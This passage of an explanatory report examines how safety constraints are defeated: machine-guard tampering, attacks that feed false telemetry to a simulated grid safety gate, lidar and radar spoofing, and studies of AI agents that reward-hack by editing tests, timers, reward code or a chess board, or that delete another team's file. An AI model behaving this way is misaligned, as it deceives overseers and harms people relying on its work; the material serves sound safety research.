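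Operators rated the added danger at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. Lüken and colleagues conclude that operators underestimate the hazard. But inspectors could estimate an operator's answers on the form when they could not ask the operator, and operators were the main respondents for that part in only 70 of the 202 cases. The operator ratings were similar whether or not company staff had helped fill in the form, which makes it less likely that the inspectors' guesses produced the gap.

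The type of safeguard also seems to matter. In the later survey, 45.4% of respondents reported that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, compared with 14.9% for light barriers, two-hand controls and similar devices. DGUV attributes the difference to light barriers and similar devices getting in the way less. These devices are also generally harder to defeat with simple tools, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

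### When superiors know

Where superiors tolerated tampering, respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. For permanent defeats, the figures were 10.9% and 5.7%. Respondents with tolerant superiors were also twice as likely to report that a defeated safeguard had at some time caused an accident (36.8% against 17.9%). DGUV takes this as a sign that managers have a huge influence on safety. That is plausible, since a superior who tolerates tampering removes the penalty from the earlier calculation of when tampering is worthwhile.

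But the survey asked whether a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard, and superiors are more likely to become aware of one where more safeguards are defeated. If a superior notices each defeat with a probability of 10%, the chance of noticing at least one is 19% in a company with two defeats and 65% in a company with ten. Awareness would therefore correlate with the number of defeats even if managers had no influence on whether workers defeated safeguards.

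Company size could also explain part of the difference. In companies with fewer than 50 employees, 59.1% of respondents knew of a case in which a manager was aware, and the estimated share of affected machines was 37.1%. In large companies, the figures were 45% and 23.1%. Small companies may have less money for machines with convenient safeguards. In its analysis by size, DGUV mistakenly attributes all the respondents who found defeating at least sometimes acceptable to small companies. These respondents made up 18.6% of the total, but only 14% of all respondents came from small companies.

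### Rating the incentive before an accident

The insurers used the findings on motive to develop an assessment matrix, which IFA's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) lists among the study's results. The assessor lists every task done on a machine, from setup to cleaning, and the operating modes available for each. The assessor then records whether a worker can do the task with the safeguard in place, and whether the benefit of defeating the safeguard, such as saving time or getting a better view, is slight or considerable. The incentive is strongest when the worker can't do the task without defeating the safeguard. ISO 14119 also has an annex on the motivation to defeat interlocks.

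*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes trials at four companies of an extended version of the tool, which lists 72 possible incentives to bypass safeguards. On one conveyor, the tool rated the probability that workers would bypass an interlocked enclosure as high for clearing jams and moderate for weekly cleaning. For another machine, which workers could monitor from outside the enclosure, it found no incentive and rated the probability as low. A company can use such results to decide which tasks on a machine need a better solution.

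The ratings are subjective, and the study recommends involving operators because safety staff don't run the machines. It relied on safety staff to judge whether the results were accurate, and it did not measure whether bypassing fell afterwards. IFA, which now offers an app for the same purpose, says companies must not put a machine into service if there is a high incentive to bypass its safeguards, because they cannot consider it safe.

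### Making the switch harder to fool

ISO 14119 advises designers on reducing the motivation to defeat an interlock, and then on making it harder to defeat. One measure that makes it harder is a coded actuator, which operates only a matching switch. The standard calls the coding low-level if there are up to nine different codes, medium-level for 10 to 1,000 and high-level for more. If a manufacturer uses its codes equally often, a spare actuator from another machine has a one in four chance of working when there are four codes and a one in a thousand chance when there are 1,000.

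Coding does not prevent the most common method in the 2006 study, because the door's own tongue always has the right code. Designers can make that method harder by using one-way screws or fastenings that a worker cannot unscrew. They can also mount the switch out of workers' reach or build it into the door's hinge. DGUV's 2006 report favours such designs but notes that hidden or permanent mountings are hard to introduce because they complicate manufacture and maintenance.

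The machine's controller can also run a plausibility test, which checks whether the switch's signals fit what the machine is doing. Suppose a worker has to open the door to remove each finished part. If the controller has counted 50 parts but the switch has registered no opening, someone has probably put a tongue in the switch, and the controller can stop the machine. A worker can still pass the test by pulling the tongue out and pushing it back in for every part, but that uses up some of the time saved. The worker must also be unable to change the test program.

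The 2006 report expects that as long as people cannot operate the machine without defeating the interlock, all such obstacles will change only how they defeat it. It therefore puts more emphasis on removing the motive to do so. A designer can add a mode in which the machine moves slowly with the door open, but only while the worker holds down an enabling switch. The report is more cautious about a "process observation" mode, which allows operation with very limited protection, because workers often misused it. The worker chooses the mode, which makes it another input that the constrained person controls.

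There is little evidence of how well these measures work. In the later survey, 72.4% of respondents considered intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell people from machinery, particularly effective. A clear commitment by management came next, at 66.9%, and 53.5% chose safeguards that are harder to defeat. These are opinions, and neither German survey compared the same machines before and after a change.

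Stricter rules may have made the problem worse for a time. The 2006 report suggests that manufacturers, unsure how to comply with European machinery rules that became binding in 1995, may have enclosed their machines so thoroughly that workers had more reason to defeat the guards. The evidence is the number of newer machines among the documented cases. But the number of machines of each age in use is unknown, so the cases don't show whether guards on newer machines were more likely to be defeated.

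A company could test a redesign with records from its own controllers. If a machine needs one door opening per part, the ratio of recorded openings to parts should be close to one, and a much lower ratio suggests a defeated switch. Comparing the ratio before and after the change, on both redesigned machines and similar unchanged ones, would estimate the effect better than asking people for their impressions.

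## Experiments that feed a safety gate false measurements

In November 2026, Xia sent the same dangerous requests to several constraint layers in a simulated power network and falsified the data the layers relied on. Other researchers have used lasers, mirrors and false position data against real vehicles.

### A solar feeder with a hidden true state

Xia simulated a feeder, the part of a power grid that runs from a substation to local customers. The feeder is a standard 123-node test network with 26 added solar installations, which have a combined capacity of 8.13 megawatts. When the installations send power back towards the substation, the voltage along the line rises. The operator caps their output to keep the voltage from exceeding 105% of its nominal value. An agent asks to lift the caps on a group of two to five installations, and a gate approves or rejects the request.

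The gate takes the present voltages from a state estimate and uses a computer model of the feeder to predict how far the extra solar power would raise them. It approves the request if every predicted voltage is within the limit and the residual tests find no bad data. The estimate relies on sensors at a few points along the line, telemetry from the solar installations and forecasts of customers' demand, which are typically off by 30%. The agent uses the same estimate and model.

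A separate, hidden simulation represents the real feeder. Xia ran 1,654 cases with accurate data, falsified telemetry or a wrong record. In each case, the request would bring the highest true voltage to 104–104.95% of nominal, which is safe, or 105.05–106.5%, which is unsafe. With accurate data, the gate approved only 3% of the unsafe requests and rejected only 3% of the safe ones.

### Why false telemetry steers the estimate

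Liu and colleagues proved that false readings leave the residual unchanged if they fit the network's equations. On this feeder, false solar telemetry comes close to fitting with almost no effort from the attacker, because few other instruments measure the same thing. Xia calculates each reading's leverage, the share of a change in the reading that carries over into its estimated value. A typical solar power reading has a leverage of 99%, so if an attacker understates an installation's output by 100 kilowatts, the estimated output falls by 99 kilowatts and only 1 kilowatt remains in the residual. These readings are nearly what engineers call critical measurements, which no other measurement can check.

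In the main test, the attacker controlled the telemetry of all 26 installations and knew the gate's model and its other measurements. For each request, the attacker computed the least conspicuous set of false values that would bring the predicted voltages below the limit. These values typically raised the chi-square statistic by 0.9, while triggering the alarm would have taken an increase of about 30. The gate approved 95% of the 147 unsafe requests.

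A stricter limit gave poor protection. When the gate required predicted voltages to stay half a percentage point below the limit, it approved 71% of the unsafe requests under attack and rejected 51% of the safe ones when the data were accurate. With a margin of one percentage point, it approved 22% of the unsafe requests but rejected every safe one. An attacker who knows the margin can falsify measurements so that the predicted voltages fall just within the stricter limit.

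Xia also tested an attacker who controls only the telemetry of the installations making the request. This attacker more closely resembles an agent that can influence its own inputs. The gate approved only 39% of the unsafe requests, because unaltered telemetry from the other installations often contradicted the false values. Without its residual tests, the gate would have approved 97%.

### Recomputing the limit from an independent meter

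To check doubtful readings, the gate requested new voltage readings from four of the solar installations and compared them with the estimate. It still approved 94% of the unsafe requests because the attacker sent the same false values again.

This attacker cannot access customers' electricity meters. Xia let the gate read up to four of them. The gate approved 58% of the unsafe requests when it only checked whether the readings were consistent with the estimate, but 3% when it added the predicted rise to each reading and compared the sum with the limit.

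Suppose the true voltage is 103.8% of nominal, the falsified estimate is 103.1%, and the extra solar power will add 1.6 percentage points. The original gate predicts 104.7% and approves the request, although the voltage will reach 105.4%. An independent meter reads 103.8%, which is 0.7 points above the estimate. The meter's standard error is about 0.3 points, so the gap is only a little over two standard errors, and a test that compares the two values and seldom raises false alarms would not flag it. If the gate instead adds 1.6 points to the meter's reading, it predicts 105.4% and rejects the request.

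The consistency test allows the request unless the meter readings provide strong evidence that the estimate is wrong, whereas the recomputed limit allows it only if the readings themselves show enough room for the extra power.

The gate's safety also depends on which meters it checks. Xia's version checks those where the model predicts the largest voltage rise. When the gate instead checked those with the highest predicted voltage, unsafe approvals rose from 3% to 15%, because an attacker could lower the estimate at the most dangerous point and keep the gate from checking there.

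| How the gate checks a request | Unsafe approved, all solar telemetry false | Unsafe approved, only the requesters' telemetry false | Unsafe approved, wrong phase in the records | Safe rejected, accurate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data and residual tests | 95% | 39% | 42% | 3% |
| Same, with a margin of 1 percentage point | 22% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Asks the solar installations again | 94% | 35% | 41% | 3% |
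| Independent meters, consistency only | 58% | 32% | 40% | 4% |
| Independent meters, limit recomputed | 3% | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Same, with a trial release | 3% | 3% | 12% | 22% |

The trial release in the last row is the small probe described earlier, set here to a quarter or half of the request. It added almost no protection against the false telemetry in this attack, which misstates the starting voltage but hardly changes the predicted rise.

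### The same meters inside the estimator

An engineer could also feed the four meter readings into the state estimate, since more data normally improve an estimate. Xia compared this with using the readings to recompute the limit. Both gates were tuned on half of the cases to reject 10% of safe requests, then tested on the other half. Under attack, the gate that recomputed the limit approved 8.4% of the unsafe requests in the test half, and the gate that added the readings to its state estimate approved 31.9%. Both gates rejected 15% to 18% of safe requests in that half, more than intended, with no significant difference between them.

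The estimator treats the honest meters' readings as just a few more measurements, weighed against false telemetry with similar claimed accuracy and high leverage. The meters therefore typically removed only 16% of the error the attacker had introduced. In the example, that would raise the estimate from 103.1% to about 103.2%, and the gate would still approve. Even with 16 meters, the enlarged estimate let through 15% of the unsafe requests, about as many as the recomputed limit did with one meter.

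When Xia divided the solar telemetry's weight by 256, the gap nearly closed. The estimator approved 10.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from 8.4%. But someone has to decide in advance which channel to distrust. When only the requesting installations sent false data, this estimator approved about 8 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than the recomputed limit did. An estimate can therefore work better when most of its inputs are not falsified and can be checked against one another.

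### An attack on the predicted effect

In the earlier tests, the attacker targeted the original gate. Xia then let the attacker choose a different attack for each gate. The attacker knew exactly how each gate worked and which meters it would read, but not the readings themselves. The gate with independent meters and a trial release approved 87% of 143 new unsafe requests.

The attacker had found a second input to falsify. The gate no longer took the present voltage from the estimate, but it still used solar telemetry to predict how much the voltage would rise. Its model added the requested increase to each installation's reported output and capped the total at the installation's rated maximum.

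Suppose an installation rated at 500 kilowatts is producing 100 and asks to produce 300 more. If it falsely reports an output of 350, the model calculates that it can add only 150 and predicts about half the true rise. A trial release of half the request adds 150 kilowatts, which matches the model's prediction, so the trial also looks normal. The gate therefore adds too small a predicted rise to accurate meter readings.

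The repair started the prediction from the operator's output cap, which telemetry cannot alter. This changed the predicted rise by at most 0.004% on accurate data, and the repair reduced the attacker's success rate from 87% to 20%. After the same repair, the gate that fed the meters into its estimate still approved 78%, and the version that gave solar telemetry little weight approved 36%.

The remaining 20% came mostly from indirect effects. Some solar installations adjust their behaviour at certain voltages, so a false estimate can still change their predicted behaviour. Xia had predicted that at least 90% of the attacks would shift the predicted rise by no more than 0.2%, but only 71% stayed within that bound. Most of the violations the gate approved were small. It approved 1.7% of the requests that would exceed the limit by more than half a percentage point.

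The 20% figure applies only to the attacks Xia tried, which came from a fixed list of 18 candidates per request. A more inventive attacker might do better, just as this one did better than the previous one. The repair also shows how easy it is to overlook part of an input channel. Xia had designed the gate for independence but still left a path from the suspect telemetry into the final calculation.

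### When the records are wrong

Independent meters were less useful against errors in the feeder's records. The feeder has three phases, separate conductors with their own voltages, and its records label each solar installation with the phase it connects to. When one label was wrong, the original gate approved 42% of the unsafe requests because its model added the new power to the wrong conductor. Recomputing the limit from independent meters reduced this only to 28%.

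The meters were accurate, but the gate took their phase labels from the same records, so it could check a correct voltage from the wrong phase. The trial release helped because the actual rise did not match the model. The two checks together reduced unsafe approvals to 12%, but they also rejected 30% of the safe requests in these cases. Xia counts those rejections as correct because the gate's model was wrong and an operator should look at it.

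Other errors were easier to handle. When the records understated the electrical impedance of a branch line, the original gate approved 24% of unsafe requests and the full gate approved 10%. The residual tests caught gross errors, such as a switch recorded in the wrong position, but the gate then rejected every safe request until someone corrected the record.

When a phase label was wrong but there was no attack, readings from the solar installations were almost as useful as independent meters. Recomputing the limit from the installations' own voltages let through 29% of the unsafe requests, compared with 28% for the independent meters. The separate channel offered little advantage because the installations' telemetry had not been falsified. Under attack, recomputing the limit from the installations' voltages let through 82% of the unsafe requests. Independent meters bought to protect against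 an attacker therefore can't be expected to fix a bad database.

### What requests near the limit can show

With every request so close to the limit, Xia's full gate rejected 22% of the safe ones even when the data were accurate, mainly because a meter that reads slightly high can push the sum over the limit. Without the trial release, the gate rejected 56% of the safe requests that would end within a quarter of a percentage point of the limit, but only 1% of those that would end between three-quarters of a point and a full point below it. A feeder where most requests end further below the limit would lose much less solar power. The operator could also use the extra check only for requests with a small predicted margin.

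More meters make the gate safer but more restrictive. Increasing the number of meters from one to sixteen reduced approvals of unsafe requests under the main attack from 19% to 0.2%, but raised false rejections from 11% to 37%, because each meter adds another chance for an error to push a reading across the limit. Reducing the meters' fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1% lowered both rates, with unsafe approvals falling from 4.0% to 1.4% and false rejections from 36% to 9%.

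The 95% figure is also specific to this setting, where the attacker only had to hide violations of up to one and a half percentage points. The original gate approved 83% of violations larger than half a point, and hiding a much larger violation would require a larger, more visible falsification. Solar telemetry would also have less influence on a feeder with more sensors.

The comparison between the gates is more likely to carry over than the rates. Every gate judged the same requests, and those that used meters saw the same readings with the same errors, so luck in the readings cannot explain why one way of using the meters beat another. The explanation for the difference also does not depend on the limit, because an estimator will underuse a few honest readings wherever false ones have high leverage.

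Xia tested one feeder, at single moments of steady operation, and all the requests near the limit came from downstream of the same voltage regulator. The simulated meters returned readings immediately, while real ones can take minutes, during which cloud cover and demand may change. Nobody has yet shown how the gate would perform on a working feeder.

### Language models that propose the release

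In the tests described so far, it did not matter who made the request. Xia also had three of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, decide on the requests. Each model could run the state estimate, predict the effect of a release, read up to twelve independent meters and try part of the release before it approved, reduced, rejected or escalated the request. The tools labelled every result with its sources.

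The models failed less often than the original gate, although Xia had expected them to fail as often because they saw the same false estimate. They had no gate and no instructions to verify anything, but they read independent meters in 89% to 100% of trials. Under attack, they detected readings above the estimate and cut back, rejected or escalated the request. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests broke the limit, while a simple program that trusted the estimate broke it every time.

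This habit weakened when the request data included a misleading note, supposedly from the company managing the installations, saying that verification was not required. Haiku granted two of 29 unsafe requests in full without checking any meters. Sonnet granted one after reading twelve meters, all of them at the installations making the request and none where the feeder model predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. These numbers are small, but Sonnet's mistake shows that an agent can check many meters and still miss the relevant ones.

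Wrong phase labels caused more violations, four for Haiku and one for Sonnet in 23 unsafe requests each. Written instructions on how to verify a request did not clearly help. With them, Haiku's violations fell from four to one, but Sonnet's rose from one to four and Opus's from none to two. Differences of this size could easily be chance. Without written instructions, the models committed eight violations in total under the note or the wrong labels, and an enforced gate with independent meters would have blocked seven of them.

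The models were also more cautious than necessary. On safe requests with accurate data, they released 68% to 76% of the requested solar power, while the simple trusting program combined with the gate released 96%.

In a further experiment, Xia offered the gate to Haiku and Sonnet as a tool they could call before deciding. Haiku called it in 93% of trials and Sonnet in all of them. Making the call mandatory did not reduce violations. Out of 164 unsafe requests, Haiku had 10 violations when the call was voluntary and 12 when it was mandatory, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. Neither difference is statistically significant. Almost all the violations came from requests that the gate had wrongly passed, mostly because of wrong phase labels, so forcing a model to call it more often could not prevent them.

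A program that ignored the voluntary tool caused 72 violations. Making the tool mandatory prevented them all, but it also blocked every release because the program never obtained an approval. For the two models, the requirement reduced safe solar output by 2 to 5 percentage points, a modest loss in exchange for protection if a future agent or note makes checking less common.

These trials provide little evidence about an agent motivated to make the limit fail. Someone else had falsified the data, the models gained nothing from an unsafe release, and Xia had given them well-labelled tools and an honest channel. All three models also belong to one family.

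### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

Xia assumes that the attacker controls the telemetry. Experiments on vehicles have tested whether someone can falsify a sensor's readings in practice, and whether the vehicle then behaves dangerously. Many self-driving cars detect obstacles with lidar, which measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a 2025 conference paper by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, describes a roadside device that finds a car's lidar by its infrared light, follows it and floods it with laser pulses. On a private road, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof at 60 kilometres an hour past a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The device began its attack from about 110 metres away. When the car was 20 to 30 metres from the pedestrian, the detection software missed the pedestrian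 96% of the time under attack and never without it.

The car needs about 20 metres to brake from 60 kilometres an hour, and even half a second to detect the pedestrian and react would add about 8 metres. So if an attack works until the car is 20 metres from the pedestrian, the car cannot stop in time.

Results were less clear for a newer lidar that marks its pulses so that it can recognise their reflections. Sato and colleagues developed a faster attack to get around this. Beyond 50 metres, the software always detected the pedestrian when there was no attack, but never did under attack at 60 kilometres an hour. At 20 to 30 metres, it missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the test cannot show whether the attack had any effect at that range.

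Sato and colleagues tested the attack on a small test vehicle running Autoware, an open-source self-driving program. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it failed to detect the inflatable car and drove into it at a speed the researchers had limited to 5 kilometres an hour. In another test, at 15 kilometres an hour, they projected a false wall and the vehicle stopped in front of it. No vehicle in these experiments drove itself at 60 kilometres an hour, so the claim that the attack would cause a serious crash combines results from separate tests.

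A much cheaper attack uses mirrors. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), Yahia, Alla and colleagues used about $60 of mirror tiles to make a real vehicle running Autoware brake for obstacles that did not exist. If a mirror stands 10 metres from the lidar and reflects its beam onto a wall 5 metres from the mirror, the lidar registers an object 15 metres away in the direction of the mirror. A mirror at another angle can hide a real obstacle by sending the beam away from it. As with the cold pack on the thermostat, the falsification happens before the measurement, and the sensor works correctly. The lidar receives its own pulses back, so marking the pulses does not reveal the deception.

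### What a second kind of sensor adds

A car can check its lidar readings against its cameras and radar, which a laser aimed at the lidar does not affect. Sato and colleagues consider this a possible defence but did not test it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, describes how a false lidar object could make a car brake. One condition is that lidar outweighs the other sensors when the car combines their readings.

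Combining sensors can fail for the same reason as Xia's enlarged estimate. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five programs that merge camera and radar data, altering one sensor at a time in recordings of real traffic. Moderately blurring or distorting the camera images severely degraded the results, even though the radar data were intact. False radar data did much less damage. The programs rely mainly on the camera's detailed images, and they filter the sparse radar points or give them less weight, so accurate radar data do little to correct false camera data. Zhou and colleagues recommend that programs estimate how reliable each sensor is and check whether the sensors agree.

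Requiring two sensors to agree gives no protection if an attacker can falsify both. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) inserted matching false objects into a vehicle's camera and lidar data, and the program that combined the data accepted 342 of 400 (85.5%). The experiment changed the data directly, which is easier than aligning two physical attacks on a moving car, so it shows only what the program would accept.

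Comparing two measurements from one sensor is an even weaker check. Automotive radar measures both distance and speed, and *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021) demonstrates a signal that falsifies both together. The radar registers a car 60 metres ahead that brakes at 10 metres per second squared and reaches zero distance in about three and a half seconds. The false distance and speed match the laws of motion exactly, so comparing them does not reveal the attack.

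Small false changes can also defeat the filters that smooth sensor noise. In a simulation from *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), an attacker gradually altered the speed reading of a car that was keeping its distance from the one ahead. A Kalman filter, which blends each reading with a prediction from the car's recent motion, followed the false trend, and the gap between the cars shrank almost to zero.

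### A safety filter in flight

*Secure Safety Filter* reports the quadrotor flights mentioned earlier, which tested a filter that allows for every plausible state. The drone had to stay inside a square 6 metres wide while its controller sent it along a path close to the edge. An ordinary safety filter ran throughout. The researchers then falsified one of the drone's position signals in four ways.

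Three of the four falsifications pushed the drone out of the square under the ordinary filter: a position frozen at 2.5 metres, a position reported at a quarter of its true value, and a position shifted by 1.5 metres. In the second case, a drone at the 3-metre boundary appears to be at 0.75 metres. The fourth falsification, random noise, did not push the drone out, because the ordinary filter keeps some distance from the edge. After the researchers switched on the secure filter, the drone returned to the square and stayed there in all four cases. Under the shifted signal it also kept further from one side than necessary, because the filter could not determine which of two positions was true and had to keep the drone safe for both.

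When no action was safe for every plausible position, the drone hovered in place. Hovering is a reasonable default for a drone in an empty test area, but an aeroplane has no equivalent.

The filter compared two copies of one navigation signal, one of which the researchers had altered in software. The flights show that the calculation runs fast enough and works with real motion and noise. They do not test whether an attacker who spoofs one satellite receiver could be stopped from spoofing the other, a few centimetres away on the same drone.

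## Experiments on AI agents that tamper with how they are measured

In most of the experiments described so far, someone other than the agent falsified the data. AI agents sometimes falsify data themselves, and the best-measured cases involve the programs that grade them. A grader tests an agent's work and returns a score, which developers use to train the agent or compare it with others. Like a constraint layer, a grader applies a rule to inputs. It often runs on the same computer as the agent, so the agent may be able to access both the rule and the inputs.

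Reward hacking is researchers' term for an agent getting a high score without doing the intended task. It includes tampering with the scoring rule, such as by editing a test, and tampering with the rule's input, such as by making a timer show the wrong time. It also includes exploiting a badly written rule or copying the answer from a folder left unlocked by mistake. Few published rates of reward hacking separate these cases.

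### Early demonstrations

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on human judgements instead of a written reward. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that showed better behaviour. One agent had to grasp an object with a simulated robot hand, but it learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the screen. The agent had changed what the evaluators saw, while the standard they applied stayed the same. The researchers added thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

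DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*, from the same year, includes a grid on which an agent waters tomatoes that keep drying out. The agent earns reward for every tomato that appears watered. One tile acts like a bucket over the agent's head, making every tomato look watered. Agents trained with standard learning algorithms learned to stay on this tile while the tomatoes dried. This is input tampering too, though the designers included the tile on purpose.

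*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) introduced four text datasets for testing detection methods. Each text comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. A detector has to distinguish real successes from cases in which every measurement is positive because something interfered with it. In one dataset, for example, some of the Python functions interfere with the tests that check them. No AI agent does the tampering in any of the datasets. The best methods beat simple ones on most of the datasets but fell short of the achievable accuracy.

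In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately rewarded a language model for taking increasingly serious shortcuts in a series of tasks. In early tasks, it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics. In a later one, it could edit a checklist, an input to its reward, so that unfinished work appeared finished. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward, a situation it had not met in training. It changed the reward rule itself by editing this code to raise its reward, but in only 45 of 32,768 trials. In seven of those, it also altered tests that might have revealed the edit. A comparison model without this training never edited the code to raise its reward in 100,000 trials.

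### Bucket or test file

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on text versions of the 2017 grids. On the tomato grid, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed score of 13.3, but its hidden score, which counts only tomatoes that are really watered, was 3.4. One version of Qwen3 scored 5.0 on both measures, so it apparently gained nothing from the bucket.

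Çağatan and Zhao listed the possible actions in the prompts but left out the goal, to keep the models from recognising a well-known test. A model on the bucket tile may therefore not have known that it was supposed to water tomatoes. They checked this explanation on a different grid, a boat race in which a badly written rule lets the agent collect reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. When they told the weaker Qwen3 model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so the missing goal explained much of its failure. Another Qwen3 model reached 48.4 without being told to complete laps.

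Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on environments of this kind. Training raised the observed reward but not the hidden one, because the models settled early on a rewarded strategy and stopped exploring before they found a safer one.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of the two kinds of tampering. A model receives some numbers and must combine them to reach a target, using each exactly once. From 2, 3 and 7, for example, it can make 13 as 2 × 3 + 7. One file contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both. During training, it earns reward whenever the test passes. A separate check, which uses the original problem and never affects the reward, shows whether the answer is correct.

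A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, trained only by reinforcement learning, learned to cheat on 60.7% of problems, always by changing the target, which is an input to the test. For example, it could change a target of 13 to 12 and answer 2 + 3 + 7, and the test would correctly confirm that the sum is 12. A version with 7 billion parameters cheated on 96.3% of problems, almost always by rewriting the test so that any answer passed, which earned the same reward.

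Before reinforcement learning, the larger model was trained on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% contained cheating. Khalifa and colleagues had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, including those that cheated. They conclude that these examples taught the model a particular way to cheat. This is plausible because o4-mini had sometimes overridden the test, but the larger model's size may also explain its behaviour.

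Cheating was not inevitable. Without the practice examples, only two of eight models learned it, and one Llama model resisted even with them.

### What recent tests count

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that leading models had cheated in its tests in several ways. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. It disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so the measured time, which was the input to its score, was too short. The model also searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned it. In other cases, models changed the scoring rule by editing the tests or the scoring code. METR found that o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on research tasks where it could see the scoring code, and in under 1% of runs on a larger collection of software tasks where it usually could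 not.

Palisade Research, another organisation that tests AI models, told models to beat a much stronger chess engine. According to *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026), o3 edited the file that stored the board, so the program applied the unchanged rules of chess to a false position. The model hacked its environment in 88% of runs and never won normally. This setup strongly favours cheating, since an honest player could only lose.

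Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks they could complete honestly, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The number of runs was limited, so the 0% result is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. Thaman distinguishes six kinds of exploit, including tampering, such as editing the program that verifies the model's work or changing the number of iterations in a speed test to improve the reported result.

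Some exploits in Thaman's other categories also falsify an input. In one task, R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, found that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented figures. Thaman classifies this as sequence manipulation because the agent skipped required steps, but the agent also gave the checker false information. Sequence manipulation made up 31% of all exploits. Another 24% used information left accessible in the task, usually without changing anything. The true share of tampering therefore depends on how tampering is defined, and the 13.9% does not measure it.

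Thaman also saw o1 and R1-Zero try to change a task's constraints when they could not meet them, mainly on harder versions. Of the exploits in this benchmark, those attempts are the closest to defeating a safety limit. Most of the others raised a score, and an agent that falsifies a score may behave differently when someone's safety depends on the number.

Harder tasks led to more exploits. Thaman made the honest work longer but left the shortcuts unchanged, so a successful honest run took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. R1-Zero's exploit rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder tasks. The two Claude models with no exploits on the standard tasks reached 1.2% and 1.8%, although neither increase is significant by itself.

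Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 difficult repairs to large open-source programs, three times each. The models could read files but not change them, and had no network access. Gui had also removed every later version of the code, so the models could not find the official repair. Most searched for it anyway, first in the project's history, then in deleted records that ordinary commands do not show, and finally in the rest of the computer. One model recognised the setup as a benchmark and looked for the repair in the original copy of the project, which it suspected might still contain it.

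None of this is tampering, and the read-only setup made tampering with files impossible. The models also differed greatly. On the ten tasks from the FFmpeg and LLVM projects, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash searched for answers on nine. Kimi K2.7 Code made only one suspicious search on those tasks, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, made that same search once and no other suspicious search across all 20 tasks.

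The security company Gray Swan reports the widest range of results. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, lists how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, as its highest rate. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer as cheating, but also counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. The agent exploited a badly written goal, since deleting the file did free the space.

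| Test | What the agents did | Kind of behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Çağatan and Zhao, tomato grid | Made dry tomatoes look watered | Input changed | GPT-5-mini: 13.3 observed, 3.4 true |
| Khalifa and colleagues, larger model | Rewrote the test | Rule changed | 96.3% of problems |
| Khalifa and colleagues, smaller model | Changed the target number | Input changed | 60.7% of problems |
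| METR, 2025 | Stopped a timer early, edited scoring code, copied answers | Input changed, rule changed, or neither | o3: about 30% on one task set, under 1% on another |
| Palisade's chess game | Edited the stored board, among other hacks | Input changed, in the board case | o3: 88% of runs |
| Thaman | Six kinds of exploit | Mixed | 0% to 13.9% of runs |
| Gui | Searched for the answer | No tampering | Nearly every model |
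| Gray Swan | Three kinds of cheating | Mixed | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs |

These rates cannot be compared because Khalifa and colleagues rewarded their models thousands of times for cheating before measuring them, while Thaman and Gray Swan tested models as their developers had released them. Very different patterns can also produce the same average. A model with a rate of 8% in Gray Swan's test could cheat every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or it could cheat occasionally in all of them. In the first case, the operator might only need to fix two tasks.

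### Whether training makes models follow the grader

Reinforcement learning may contribute to this behaviour. Thaman compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and initial training but whose later training relied much more on worked examples. V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because the models' later training also differs in other ways.

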